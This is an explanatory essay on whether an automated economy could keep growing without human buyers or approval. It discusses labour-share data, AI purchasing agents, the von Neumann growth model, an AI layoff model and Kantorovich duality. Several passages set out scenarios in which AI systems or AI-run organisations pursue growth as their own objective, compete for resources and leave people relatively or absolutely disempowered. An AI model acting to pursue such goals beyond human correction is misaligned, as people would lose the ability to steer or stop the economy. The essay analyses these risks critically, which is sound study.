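# Can an automated economy run without human consent, and what keeps markets responsive to people?

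## How markets respond to people, and the claim that an automated economy need not

A market economy organises production without a central plan. Firms decide what to make, households decide what to buy, and prices connect the two. When people want more of something than sellers have, its price rises, and firms make more of it because it has become more profitable. Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the idea that buyers' choices decide what firms produce. No real economy has fully matched this idea, because of monopolies, advertising and ignorance, but it partly explains why shops in rich countries are full of things people want.

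Some economists and AI researchers doubt that markets would stay connected to people under thorough automation. If machines did most of the work, made most of the decisions and perhaps did much of the buying, production and trade might keep growing even if people did not understand the process, like it or buy anything from it. Whether that could happen depends on what ties production to people now, which includes more than their buying.

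### Four ways of steering a market

People steer markets, including the market for coffee, by spending, working or refusing to work, owning firms, and making laws.

Customers influence what businesses sell by choosing where to spend. When a café's beans get worse and a customer starts buying her coffee across the street, her money goes to another supplier's beans. If enough customers do the same, the first café changes its beans or closes, even if its owner never learns why they left. Workers have some influence too, because the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the farmer could each be doing something else. An employer who treats them badly has to offer higher wages or leave shifts unfilled. Workers who strike use this same power deliberately and together.

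Owners can run a business as they like, within what customers and workers will accept. A woman who owns one café can close on Sundays because she wants the day off. In a listed chain, managers make that decision, and shareholders can replace them through the board. The law limits all of these people through hygiene rules, the minimum wage, import tariffs and caps on pesticide residue in coffee beans. It can also address harms that don't affect what customers buy. Coffee drinkers cannot taste whether a grower cleared forest to plant the bushes, and the damage falls on people outside the sale. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit to others that the decision-maker does not count. The European Union's 2023 deforestation regulation covers coffee for this reason.

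Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also use coffee as their example in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might slowly lose influence over the systems they depend on. They use it to show how the channels support one another. Consumers can reliably buy coffee because a great many workers, mostly out of self-interest, keep the supply chain going, and consumers have money for coffee mainly because they can do useful work themselves. If people stopped being paid, they would stop spending unless they had another source of income.

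Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish deliberate influence on the economy, such as boycotts, strikes, ethical shopping, refusing to work in certain industries and giving to causes, from unintended influence. They think the economy is driven mostly by unintended influence, through the preferences people reveal in ordinary buying and working. The woman who crossed the street, for example, was not trying to influence coffee growers. Influence that nobody consciously exercises could shrink without anyone noticing a right being taken away.

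A market can respond to people's demand and still do harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human trafficking survives as an industry because some people pay for it.

### How much spending and work count

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures final demand, which is spending on goods and services for use by people or governments and on new capital such as buildings and machines, adjusted for foreign trade. It leaves out intermediate demand, which is firms' purchases of inputs they use up in making other goods, like the café's milk.

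Household spending makes up about 69% of GDP in the United States. This is a rough estimate, made by dividing April's spending of $21,979 billion, at an annual rate, by first-quarter GDP of $31,819 billion, both official figures quoted by the consultancy RSM (2026). It is close to the last exact monthly share in YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which was 68.18% for September 2025, above the long-term average of 64.38%. The share reached 81.8% in 1932 and fell below 54% in 1942, when the government was buying for the war, according to the annual series in *Shares of gross domestic product* from FRED, the Federal Reserve's public database.

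Labour's share of income is harder to measure, and it is falling. US workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total earned from production, which in theory equals GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a December Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

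The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers only nonfarm businesses and gives a higher figure for the same quarter, 53.0%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Earlier in the year, BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter. The bureau must have revised that figure upward since, so the decimals are not very reliable.

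It is safer to use a single measure when comparing labour's share of GDP between countries. Kıvanç (2026), in the Turkish newspaper article *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53*, quotes figures from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, of 55.8% for the United States, 51.3% for China, 62.9% for Germany and 53% for the world. China's labour share is thus not far from the American one, but its household spending was only about two fifths of GDP in 2024. Investment, government spending and exports make up the rest, and China grew for decades on that pattern.

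Labour's share of income in the United States began to fall in the 1970s and fell faster in the 2000s. Economists' explanations include cheap computing, imports, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable firms, so the decline is poor evidence that the economy has stopped needing people. Part of the fall is an accounting effect, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds take their earnings as business profits and the Commerce Department counts them that way. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute thinks this explains only some of the fall. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suspects that AI may already be contributing, because it can do tasks that used to belong to highly paid people, though that would explain only the last few years of the decline.

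Household spending has meanwhile stayed high, so a growing part of it probably comes from something other than pay, such as dividends, pensions, benefits or borrowing. This income goes to different people than wages do. That affects whose wants markets respond to, because a rich household spends more than a poor one and so has more influence. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, compared two conflicting estimates of the share of consumer spending done by the top tenth of earners. The estimate from BLS survey data is roughly 20%, barely changed since 2004. The estimate from Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm, is 49% and rising.

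The estimates differ because their methods differ. According to a review by the Minneapolis Fed, Moody's does not observe purchases. It estimates each group's savings from financial data and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending, and critics find the result implausible. Surveys err in the other direction, because rich households tend to under-report their spending. If the two estimates are treated as outer limits, the average household in the top tenth spends between two and nine times as much as the average household in the rest. A person with no money has no influence through spending, however badly she needs the goods on sale. Of the four channels, only law gives each adult the same formal weight, through the vote, and only in a democracy.

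### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts by itself, for example by buying, selling or negotiating for a person or firm. If someone asks about coffee grinders, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent could compare prices and reviews on several shops' websites, order a grinder and send it back if it arrived broken.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, trace the commercial start of AI agents to January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Agents at the end of 2026 are far more capable and can work through long tasks with little supervision, alone or in teams. For a buyer, an agent can search, negotiate, add items to a basket and pay, if the user has given it a means of payment. For a seller, it can write the listing, set and update the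 price, reorder stock and handle complaints. As an example of where this leads, Hadfield and Koh cite an instruction proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do so, an agent would have to deal with suppliers, advertisers and customers its owner never meets.

Older automation, such as a vending machine, follows rules that somebody wrote. Developers instead train AI agents by rewarding outputs that score well. Hadfield and Koh liken this to drafting a contract that cannot foresee every case. They conclude that agents pursue objectives, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

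Agents also complicate the figures above. The law generally treats the person or firm behind an agent as the buyer, so when an agent picks a household's coffee, statisticians still record household spending. The 69% could stay the same even if software, rather than people, made the choices.

### Three claims in one

The claim that an automated economy could run without people can mean one or more of three things: that it could run without human buying, without human understanding or without human approval. Each needs its own evidence.

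A closed economy, as the term is used here, is one whose output all goes back into production, with no human buyer at the end. (In textbooks the term usually means a country without foreign trade.) Machines would mine ore to make chips and robots, and the robots would mine more ore. Measured GDP could keep rising, because new machines count as final demand. A formal model in which output grows while human consumption stays at zero would show that the idea is logically consistent, given the model's assumptions. Showing that it can happen in practice would require output to grow for years while households and governments bought less and less of it and firms invested expecting never to sell to people. The American economy of 1942 does not qualify, because the government was the buyer. China does not qualify either, because many of its exports end up with households abroad. A boom in building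 data centres also does not qualify, as long as the investors are counting on paying customers.

In a weak sense, economies already run without human understanding. No one understands the whole coffee market, and it works because roasters and shippers need to understand only their own work. Evidence for a more worrying version would have to show that even the people responsible for a system cannot explain what it did, or predict what it would do if they changed something, while trading continues. Laboratory experiments can test this for particular agents under particular rules, but only the record of markets that already run on software can show whether it happens when real money is involved, and how long people let it continue.

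Claims about approval are probably the hardest to support. Trafficking shows that a market can survive the disapproval of nearly everyone as long as a few people keep paying. A survey showing that most people dislike automated pricing is therefore weak evidence if the same people keep buying at the automated price. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the people affected tried to stop or change a market, by boycott, strike, vote or lawsuit, and failed. Even then, someone would have to show that automation caused the failure, since campaigns against entirely human industries often fail too.

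### What people consent to

"Consent" also covers several things, including agreement to a purchase. A customer who buys a coffee agrees to that coffee at that price, but not to the grower's working conditions or to the rent that drove out the other café. People living downstream of the plantation have not agreed to any of this.

Delegating a choice to software is a looser kind of agreement. A person who tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked has consented to that instruction, but she never sees the hundreds of choices the agent then makes. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways this can go wrong. The agent may buy things its user would not have chosen, which is no worse than the user making a mistake. But agents' errors can also move prices, which affects people who delegated nothing. In theory, the errors do not distort prices if each buyer is too small to move the price and the errors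 are independent of one another and cancel out on average. If millions of households used one agent with a slight lean towards one marketplace, the errors would no longer be independent or cancel out, and prices would partly reflect the lean instead of what people want. This argument relies on a model of perfect markets, and how large the effect would be in practice is an open question.

People also consent by authorising rules through politics. Political consent covers everyone in a country, including those who voted the other way, so it can deal with externalities that purchases don't address. It doesn't extend to people abroad, so an Ethiopian farmer has no vote on the European rules that decide whether her beans can be sold there.

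The last sense is the ability to refuse or leave, and the others depend heavily on it. Agreeing to a price means little when there is only one seller, as does accepting a job when the alternative is hunger. Two topics discussed later belong to this sense: how easily new sellers can enter a market, and whether a person can have an automated decision explained, reviewed or reversed.

Nobody has ever consented to a market as a whole. No one was asked whether coffee should be a commodity, and no procedure exists for asking. An automated economy would lack that kind of consent too, so it is more useful to ask how far people can correct a market, meaning whether they can notice an outcome they object to, change it through one of the four channels, and make the change last.

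Kulveit and colleagues define two degrees of losing that ability. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but steer a shrinking share of the economy, and most of what it builds might serve purposes they did not choose and perhaps cannot follow. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, even though the economy looks rich. One route to this is competition for land, energy and raw materials. If machines can use farmland more profitably than growing food, food prices rise beyond what people can pay. Both are scenarios, and the American figures so far fit neither cleanly. Labour's share is at a record low, but household spending, which relative disempowerment should reduce, remains above its long-term average.

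## Formal models of an economy without human buyers

The idea that an economy could do without human buyers is older than computers. In 1901 Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, published a study of commercial crises in England. He disagreed with the many socialists of his day who believed that capitalism must keep producing gluts because workers are too poor to buy what they make. He argued that firms are buyers too. Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), quotes his conclusion that people's total consumption can fall while total demand for goods rises.

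### Tugan-Baranovsky and his critics

Tugan-Baranovsky denied that low consumption could cause economic crises, because spending on machinery can replace spending on consumer goods. Suppose a mill dismisses a weaver who earned 100 roubles a month and spends the money on a power loom, coal and oil instead. The baker sells less, the coal merchant and the loom maker sell more, and total spending stays the same. The same holds if the mill's owner gives up expensive dinners to buy looms. As long as production shifts from bread to machinery along with the spending, everything produced can still be sold. He therefore blamed crises on bad proportions, such as too many looms for the coal supply.

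Tugan-Baranovsky based his proof on a diagram of Marx's. It divides industry into one department that makes producer goods (machines and materials) and another that makes consumer goods, and it tracks what each must buy from the other if nothing is to go unsold. Tugan-Baranovsky put in new figures, and the purchases still balanced. He then argued, in a passage that Bukharin (1925) reproduces in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, that even if machines replaced every worker but one, that worker could keep all of industry running. Industry could dig coal and iron in order to dig more coal and iron, each year using up the previous year's output, until the minerals ran out.

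Luxemburg, a leader of the German socialist left, thought the diagram proved nothing. She argued that the sums could be continued indefinitely on paper, and that Tugan-Baranovsky had never asked whether the diagram matched a real economy. Her objection still holds, and it applies equally to the more sophisticated models that came later.

Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of empirical evidence was that mining and machine-building were growing faster than the production of consumer goods in industrial countries. Luxemburg accepted this but rejected his inference from it. When labour becomes more productive, each hour of work uses up more machinery and materials, and she expected this to happen even faster under socialism, where production would serve people's needs. Karl Kautsky, then the best-known Marxist theorist in Germany, explained why the trend is misleading. A peasant household once grew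 flax and wove its own linen. By his time, hundreds of enterprises contributed to one shirt, including makers of iron rails, steam engines and the railway trucks that took cotton to port. Most of those firms sold only to other firms, but all of them depended on somebody wanting the shirt. A rising share of spending on machines is therefore still weak evidence that production has stopped depending on consumers.

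Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik economist who also disagreed with Luxemburg, took the same point further. He treated machine-making as an early stage in making consumer goods, since more looms mean more linen, and somebody has to buy the linen. He added that the extra coal for the machines would require extra miners, who need food, but that argument fails once machines can do the mining. The linen argument also fails in the extreme case, because nobody makes looms in a loop of coal and iron.

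Bukharin knew this, and replied that the extreme case would be pointless. He wrote that ordering the last worker to dig coal for the sake of coal would have the same economic importance as ordering him to spit at the ceiling all day. He was right from the point of view of human needs, but he had shown only that such an economy would be worthless to people, not that it would be impossible.

### Von Neumann's growth model

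The mathematician John von Neumann gave a proper proof of possibility with a model of a growing economy, which he presented at Princeton in 1932 and published in German in 1937. Zalai (2004) reconstructs the model in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*. The economy consists of processes that each use fixed amounts of goods at the start of a period and produce fixed amounts at the end. The input matrix, A, lists how much of each good each process uses, and the output matrix, B, lists how much it makes. A machine that wears out slowly goes in as a new machine and comes out as a slightly worn one, which counts as a different good.

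The model then has four unknowns: how intensively each process runs (a list x), the price of each good (a list p), the factor α by which everything grows each period, and the factor β by which money lent at interest grows. In equilibrium they satisfy two conditions:

Bx ≥ αAx

pB ≤ βpA

The physical condition is that this period's output must cover next period's inputs, when every process runs α times as intensively. The financial condition is that no process may earn more than the going interest on the cost of its inputs, since otherwise everyone would move into it. The model also requires that a good in surplus has a price of zero and that a process earning less than the going interest is not used.

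These rules make the growth factor and the interest factor equal. When the goods in the first condition are valued at their prices, the surplus goods drop out, and the value of output equals α times the value of inputs. When the processes in the second condition are weighted by their intensities, the idle ones drop out, and the value of output equals β times the value of inputs. The totals are the same in both cases, so α = β as long as the output is worth anything. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes this result as two problems with the same answer, finding the fastest growth that the technology allows and finding the lowest interest at which no process makes an extra profit.

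In economic terms, capital grows at the same rate it earns because von Neumann assumed that owners reinvest all their income above the necessities of life.

People appear in this model only as an input to production. According to Zalai, von Neumann's input matrix includes what workers and their households consume, alongside raw materials. For example, the inputs for a tonne of steel include a certain amount of bread for the steelworkers as well as ore and coal. The workers' consumption is fixed in advance, so their preferences don't affect what the economy makes. Von Neumann also assumed unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources. Zalai then lets the level of consumption vary and finds that a higher level always means slower growth.

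### A worked example

Take an economy with two goods, machines and energy, and with these inputs:

| Input | Needed for one machine | Needed for one unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Energy | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An economy that starts with 100 machines and 100 units of energy can make 166.7 of each for the next period. This takes 0.2 × 166.7 + 0.4 × 166.7 = 100 machines and, by the same sum, 100 units of energy. Production uses up the whole stock, and the economy grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. The two goods have the same price because their recipes mirror each other. If that price is 1, a machine costs 0.6 to make, so the interest factor is also 1.67.

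In this model, human consumption only reduces growth. If people take 10% of the output, 90 of each good remain, enough to make 150, so the growth factor falls to 1.5. (In von Neumann's accounting, people's consumption adds 0.067 to the 0.6 of inputs behind each unit of next period's output, and 1 ÷ 0.667 is 1.5.) If people take 40%, the remaining 60 of each good make exactly 100, and growth stops. If they take more, the economy shrinks.

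The example also answers another of Kautsky's objections, that Tugan-Baranovsky's figures worked only for one exceptional moment, the step from a stationary economy to a growing one. If people take 10% of output in the first period and their share halves in every period after that, output of each good rises from 100 to 150 to 237.5, while consumption of each falls from 10 to 7.5 to about 5.9. Consumption keeps falling towards zero as growth gets faster. Tugan-Baranovsky's general claim therefore holds in this model, even if his own figures were flawed.

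Adding a third good, coffee, shows what would separate such an economy from people. Suppose coffee takes machines and energy to grow. If human workers run the machine factories and drink coffee, then coffee is indirectly an input to machines, and a bad harvest slows everything. If robots run the factories, the economy can make machines and energy without coffee. QuantEcon's lecture calls such a group of goods an independent subset, meaning that the economy can make all of them without using any good from outside the group.

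Von Neumann excluded this case by assuming that every good enters every process as an input or an output. Without that assumption, he remarked, the economy might break up into disconnected parts. Zalai thinks nobody can defend the assumption on economic grounds, and John Kemeny, Oskar Morgenstern and Gerald Thompson replaced it with weaker ones in 1956. In their version, one economy can have several equilibrium growth factors, and at some of them the goods workers consume have no value. Zalai dismisses those solutions as "mathematical artefacts" because no economy could sustain them for long. That judgement is sensible if production needs labour, as Zalai assumes, but full automation would remove the reason for it.

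Suppose two economies of this kind grow side by side from equal size, one consuming 10% of its output and the other nothing. After ten periods the first is about 58 times its original size and the second about 165 times, so their shares of the combined total are 26% and 74%. People in the first economy consume about 58 times as much as they did at the start, so their disempowerment is relative, not absolute. If the machines also passed on inherited code, the growth of the two economies would become a process of selection, which needs a different kind of model.

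That reassuring result depends on von Neumann's assumption of unlimited resources, so the two economies in the example never compete for ore, land or sunlight. If resources were limited, growth of 50% or more per period would soon make them compete, and the larger economy would have three times as much to bid with.

### Who would want such an economy

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong from November 2026, makes the same argument without matrices. It responds to the common question of who will buy the products if AI takes all the jobs by arguing that demand has no value in itself. A farmer could feed his crop to lions, but he would get nothing back. People trade to get something in return, and an AI company can use energy, do work for other companies and buy from them just as people do. If the chain of trade must end in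 some final good, the post argues, that good can be growth, with each company producing in order to own more territory.

The post is right on the narrow point that an economy can run without human buyers, as the two-good example shows. Machine makers spend their revenue on energy, energy makers spend theirs on machines, and everything sells as long as both spend all they earn.

But a proof that such growth is feasible does not explain why anyone would choose it. Von Neumann's model assumes that whoever receives the interest of 67% per period reinvests all of it forever, and it includes no reason for doing so. A human owner might do this for a while, out of ambition or because rivals do, but could stop at any time and spend the interest on a house. An economy of such owners would run without human buying but still depend on human approval. An economy could run without that approval only if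 the reinvesting were done by organisations that nobody can redirect, or by AI systems pursuing growth as their own objective.

In response, the post predicts expanding AI-run "blobs", some with a few humans in charge and others fully automated, and argues that competition will make them all behave alike. The example partly supports this, since the economy that consumed 10% did fall behind. But an economy can fall behind without disappearing. To conclude that it would disappear, the post adds that the blobs fight over resources by military as well as economic means, a separate claim that von Neumann's model does not address. The model also does not show whether owning some of the capital would protect people.

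In one reply to the post, a commenter called Random Developer describes the robots building yachts directly for billionaires, without human workers. That economy is not closed, because the billionaires are human buyers. It is an extreme version of today's concentration of spending. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, answered that the robots could equally build yachts for other robots, which would be a closed economy.

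### The argument that layoffs destroy demand

Other people have the opposite worry, that firms need human buyers and will ruin themselves by laying off their customers. By February 2026 investors were asking, among other questions, whether consumer demand could dry up and cause profitable businesses to fail, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026).

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, asked why firms that can see this coming would not hold back. They imagine N identical firms in one industry. Each starts with human workers doing all its tasks and chooses what fraction, a, to hand over to AI. Three quantities determine the choice:

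- s is the saving on each task, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- k measures how quickly automation gets harder, since firms begin with the easy tasks.
- d is the spending that the industry loses for each task automated. It equals the wage, times the part of it that the displaced worker does not recover from a new job or from benefits, times the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods.

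All the firms sell at one market price and produce the same amount, so they split the industry's revenue equally. When one firm automates a task it keeps the whole saving s, but the lost spending d is spread over all N firms, and its own share is only d/N. The firm's gain from automating a little more is therefore

s − d/N − ka

and it stops when this reaches zero, at a = (s − d/N)/k. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of d and stop at a = (s − d)/k. The difference is d(1 − 1/N)/k. A monopolist would have no such excess, and the excess grows with the number of competitors.

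The first formula does not depend on what other firms do, so a firm that foresees everyone's layoffs and the resulting fall in sales still does best by going ahead with its own. The others' layoffs will reduce its sales either way, and if it forgoes its own layoffs, it only loses the savings.

In their example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose that AI costs 30% of the wage, that displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and that workers spend half their income in the industry. With the wage set at 1, s is 0.7 and d is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With very many firms, each firm's share of the lost spending is close to zero, so firms automate to 0.7/k, twice the joint optimum of 0.35/k. If k is 1, they automate 70% of tasks instead of 35%, and workers' total income falls to 51% of its original level instead of about 76%. Owners don't benefit either, because at twice the joint optimum the extra cost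 of automating difficult tasks and the lost sales cancel out the whole gain, leaving firms with the same profit as if they had automated nothing.

The "cooperative" rate in this comparison is the one that maximises the firms' joint profits, as a cartel of all the firms would choose. It gives no weight to workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose this benchmark because it is the least favourable to intervention. A planner who also cared about wages would want even less automation.

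In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) recognised this as Marx's idea that competition forces each firm into choices that make sense for the firm but undermine the conditions all firms depend on. Tugan-Baranovsky's opponents would also have recognised it.

### Why a tax works in the model and other policies do not

The problem lies in what each firm gains from automating one more task, so only a policy that changes this gain can solve it. A basic income, an equal unconditional payment to everyone, adds the same amount to the industry's sales whatever any firm does. It makes people better off but doesn't change the formula for *a*. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of a firm's profit whatever the firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

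Workers can bargain for severance pay, which replaces some of their lost spending and reduces d. But bargaining still fails, because most of the damage from a firm's layoffs falls on rival firms, which are not part of the negotiation. An agreement among the firms would address this damage, but each member would gain by breaking it, and firms cannot easily check how much their rivals have automated. If only some firms sign, they take account only of the losses they cause one another.

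A tax of d(1 − 1/N) on each automated task charges the firm for exactly the loss it inflicts on the others, so the firm's own optimum matches the joint one. The table gives the results for seven firms, with k = 1 and the other numbers as before. With these values, the joint optimum is to automate 35% of tasks.

| Policy | Share of tasks that firms automate |
|---|---|
| No policy | 65% |
| Basic income | 65% |
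| Tax on profits, at any rate | 65% |
| Firms share all their profits with workers | 61% |
| Five of the seven firms agree to cooperate | 45% for the five, 65% for the other two |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% |

Retraining reduces excess automation by helping displaced workers recover their pay. If they recovered 65% of it instead of 30%, the excess would halve, from 30 percentage points to 15. If they recovered all of it, the excess would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each would capture only part of the extra spending it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because past displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses.

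They have since softened their conclusion. In March 2026 they wrote that only an automation tax could remove the distortion. In the abstract that Ganz quoted in August, they wrote that such a tax can remove it, without claiming that it is the only remedy. In a revision of 20 November, they claim that the effect can survive in a model of the whole economy when adjustment is slow, and that other policies may not necessarily eliminate it.

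### What the layoff result depends on

The most important assumption is that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, so money that moves from wages to profits leaves the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this in an extension, letting owners spend a fraction h of their profits on the industry's goods. Each automated task then reduces spending in the industry by d − hs. With the illustrative numbers and no integration costs, this loss is zero when owners spend half of their profits there, and automation raises the industry's sales when they spend more. If the lost spending d exceeds the saving s, owners cannot make up the loss even by spending all of their profits there.

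The excess automation is harder to eliminate. With seven firms and integration costs as in the table, owners who spent half their profits in the industry would lower the rate only from 65% to 61%. The last tasks that a firm automates save it almost nothing after integration costs, so they yield hardly any profit for owners to spend, while the displaced workers lose most of their wages. The excess disappears only as owners come close to spending all their profits. This is close to von Neumann's assumption that all income above necessities returns as purchases. The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they start from opposite assumptions about what owners do with their money.

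The basic version of the layoff model also assumes that every firm produces the same quantity however much it automates, and that the price adjusts until everything sells. When displaced workers spend less, the price falls and firms lose revenue, but production never drops. The model therefore cannot show that an economy without wages would stop producing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related weakness in the version where AI raises output. Their measure of welfare counts money, so it misses the gain to consumers from lower prices.

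The trap also arises only if automation stays fairly difficult. With the same numbers but k below 0.35, a cartel would automate every task too, so competition would add nothing to the harm. The model is least informative about the case that worries people most, in which AI does everything cheaply. Workers would then lose most of their income, but not because firms failed to cooperate, so a tax designed to correct that failure would have nothing to correct.

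Other changes to the model do not remove the excess. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but this only delays the problem. Letting new firms enter can make it worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss. More productive AI also increases the excess, because each firm automates partly to take sales from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms do it.

There is little published criticism of the model. In the newsletter post *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, aiwithmike objects that it covers a single closed industry of identical firms, treats the costs and abilities of AI as known and fixed, and sets owners' consumption to zero, and adds that rapid re-employment at higher wages could reverse the result. These are fair complaints, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss most of them. They argue that adding more industries would strengthen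 the effect, because people who lose their jobs in one industry also spend less in the others. That follows only if owners' profits do not flow back into spending, so a model of several industries would have to track where owners' money goes.

The model predicts that if the trap were operating, mass layoffs would coincide with falling profits across an industry, most visibly where many small competitors use the most capable AI. Cost-cutting technology, by contrast, normally raises profits, at least for a time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test the prediction, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a diagnosis of the present economy.

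### The deficient-demand stress test

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) examines a similar fear for a whole economy. Chen presents the paper as a stress test of what happens if several unfavourable conditions hold at once, not as a forecast. In the spiral it describes, firms replace workers, wages and then consumption fall, profits come in below expectations, and firms respond by automating more to cut costs. The creation of new work for people counteracts this spiral, and has historically offset much of the effect of automation. Depending on which is faster, labour's share of income holds steady, declines to a new lower level, or collapses.

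The two models differ on how weak demand affects a firm's decisions. In the layoff model it has no effect, because a firm considers only how automating its next task changes its profit, so a basic income does not change automation. In Chen's model weak demand pushes firms to automate, so government transfers that support spending also slow layoffs. If AI capability grows by 20% a year in that model, a 10% transfer rate introduced within six months keeps labour's share above 40%, while without any response the share falls towards zero. Governments choosing between transfers and an automation tax would need to know which model describes firms more accurately, and neither paper has tested that.

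In Chen's scenario of 20% annual growth in capability, consumption falls by 5 to 12% over ten years without intervention. For comparison, US consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. But when Chen ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters, new work absorbed the displaced workers in the median run. About 14% of the runs ended in a crisis, with demand falling short by more than 30%. That share depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

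Chen assumes that workers spend 85% of their income and owners spend 15% of theirs. The figure for owners comes from Chen's formula, which makes the two shares add up to 100%, rather than from data. The paper cites estimates of 30 to 40% for owners. Chen acknowledges this and adds that with a realistic figure, the spiral would be weaker and AI would have to progress faster to cause a collapse.

With the paper's parameter values, Chen's formula puts that threshold speed at about 44% capability growth a year, even with no new work for people. The "extreme" scenario, which Chen presents as an illustration of collapse, assumes 40%, which is below the threshold. Either the formula or the label must be wrong, and this weakens the claim that the simulations show where stable adjustment turns into crisis.

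The data behind the spiral are suggestive at best. Across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. The same was true between 2015 and 2019, before the current AI tools existed, and the slowdown after 2019 was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Chen also relies on an estimate from Moody's Analytics that the top fifth of earners do 59% of consumer spending, and critics dispute the firm's method for measuring the spending of the rich. Chen's paper seems to have drawn no published criticism, so the best guide to its limits is its own list of caveats, which includes the possibility that cheaper goods will make up for lower pay.

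Current spending on AI gives some idea of how owners use their money. In his essay *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (October 2026), Krugman cites an estimate that a 200-megawatt data centre costs about $8.2 billion, and notes that such a centre typically employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The same capital would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere in the American economy. Krugman argues that this investment displaces other investment, and expects it to lower wages rather than cause mass unemployment. If that is right, money is moving from uses that need many workers to uses that need few, while total spending holds up. Tugan-Baranovsky described the same shift, in which spending on coal for machines replaces spending on bread for workers.

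## Formal models of competition among machine producers

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, adding competitors makes the outcome worse. Economists more often argue that competition improves outcomes, since a firm that makes things nobody wants loses its customers to a rival. This effect depends on customers having money to spend and being able to judge what they buy. Researchers have used several formal models to examine whether it would persist if machines did all the producing.

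### A plan and a market that agree

The hopeful case builds on mathematics that Leonid Kantorovich developed for Soviet planners in 1939 to find the production plan that gets the most from factories sharing scarce inputs. His mathematics implies that firms seeking profit at the right prices would settle on the same plan. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies this result, called duality, to an economy in which machines do all the production and management.

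The model contains a list of goods and a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and makes others in fixed proportions. Nature supplies a few goods, such as land. A plan sets how fast each process runs, and it is feasible if no good runs short. The aim is to maximise the value of the goods that reach people, counted at market prices. Many goods, such as engines used only to make cars, have no consumer price. Kantorovich gave each of these a shadow price, which is its value worked out from what it helps to produce. A plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve it, exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

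Suppose an economy has 100 units of electricity and can make bread, chips and online tutoring. A loaf of bread or a chip takes 1 unit of electricity to make. An hour of tutoring takes 1 chip and 1 unit of electricity, and people pay 5 for it. An hour of tutoring therefore uses 2 units of electricity, including the one used to make the chip, so electricity has a shadow price of 2.5. A chip is also worth 2.5, and at these prices the tutoring firm and the chip maker both break even. Firms make bread only if a loaf sells for at least 2.5, the cost of its electricity.

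If people would pay only 2 for a loaf, all the electricity goes into 50 hours of tutoring worth 250, because it would make only 200 worth of bread. If they would pay 3, bakers can outbid chip makers for electricity. People usually pay less for the hundredth loaf than for the first, so baking expands until the price of bread falls to 2.5. A planner who knew every recipe and every price would choose the same split, but the chip maker needs to know only the prices of chips and electricity.

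In this model, competition does make machine producers serve people, but McAllester assumes, rather than proves, that human purchases are the objective. Suppose a robot builder with its own money offers 4 for every chip. Electricity is then worth 4, an hour of tutoring costs 8 to provide, and people willing to pay 5 get none. The new plan passes the same test of optimality if the robot builder counts as a buyer. Von Neumann's growth model also allows no process to earn extra profit, but its prices measure what each good adds to growth, so break-even prices can steer production towards growth as well as towards human purchases.

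The theorem also doesn't specify where people get their money. In the example, they spend 250 on tutoring, which is the cost of 100 units of electricity at 2.5 each. Every firm breaks even and nobody earns a wage, so all the money goes to whoever owns the electricity. A person who owns none and receives no transfer cannot buy anything. McAllester compares buying to voting, concedes that the rich have more votes, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone received the same basic income, but leaves fairness out of the model.

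A plan that no small change can improve may still be much worse than a very different plan. The economy would also keep changing, and McAllester leaves open whether an automated system that constantly adjusted production would continue to respond to what people buy.

### The first welfare theorem and buyers' mistakes

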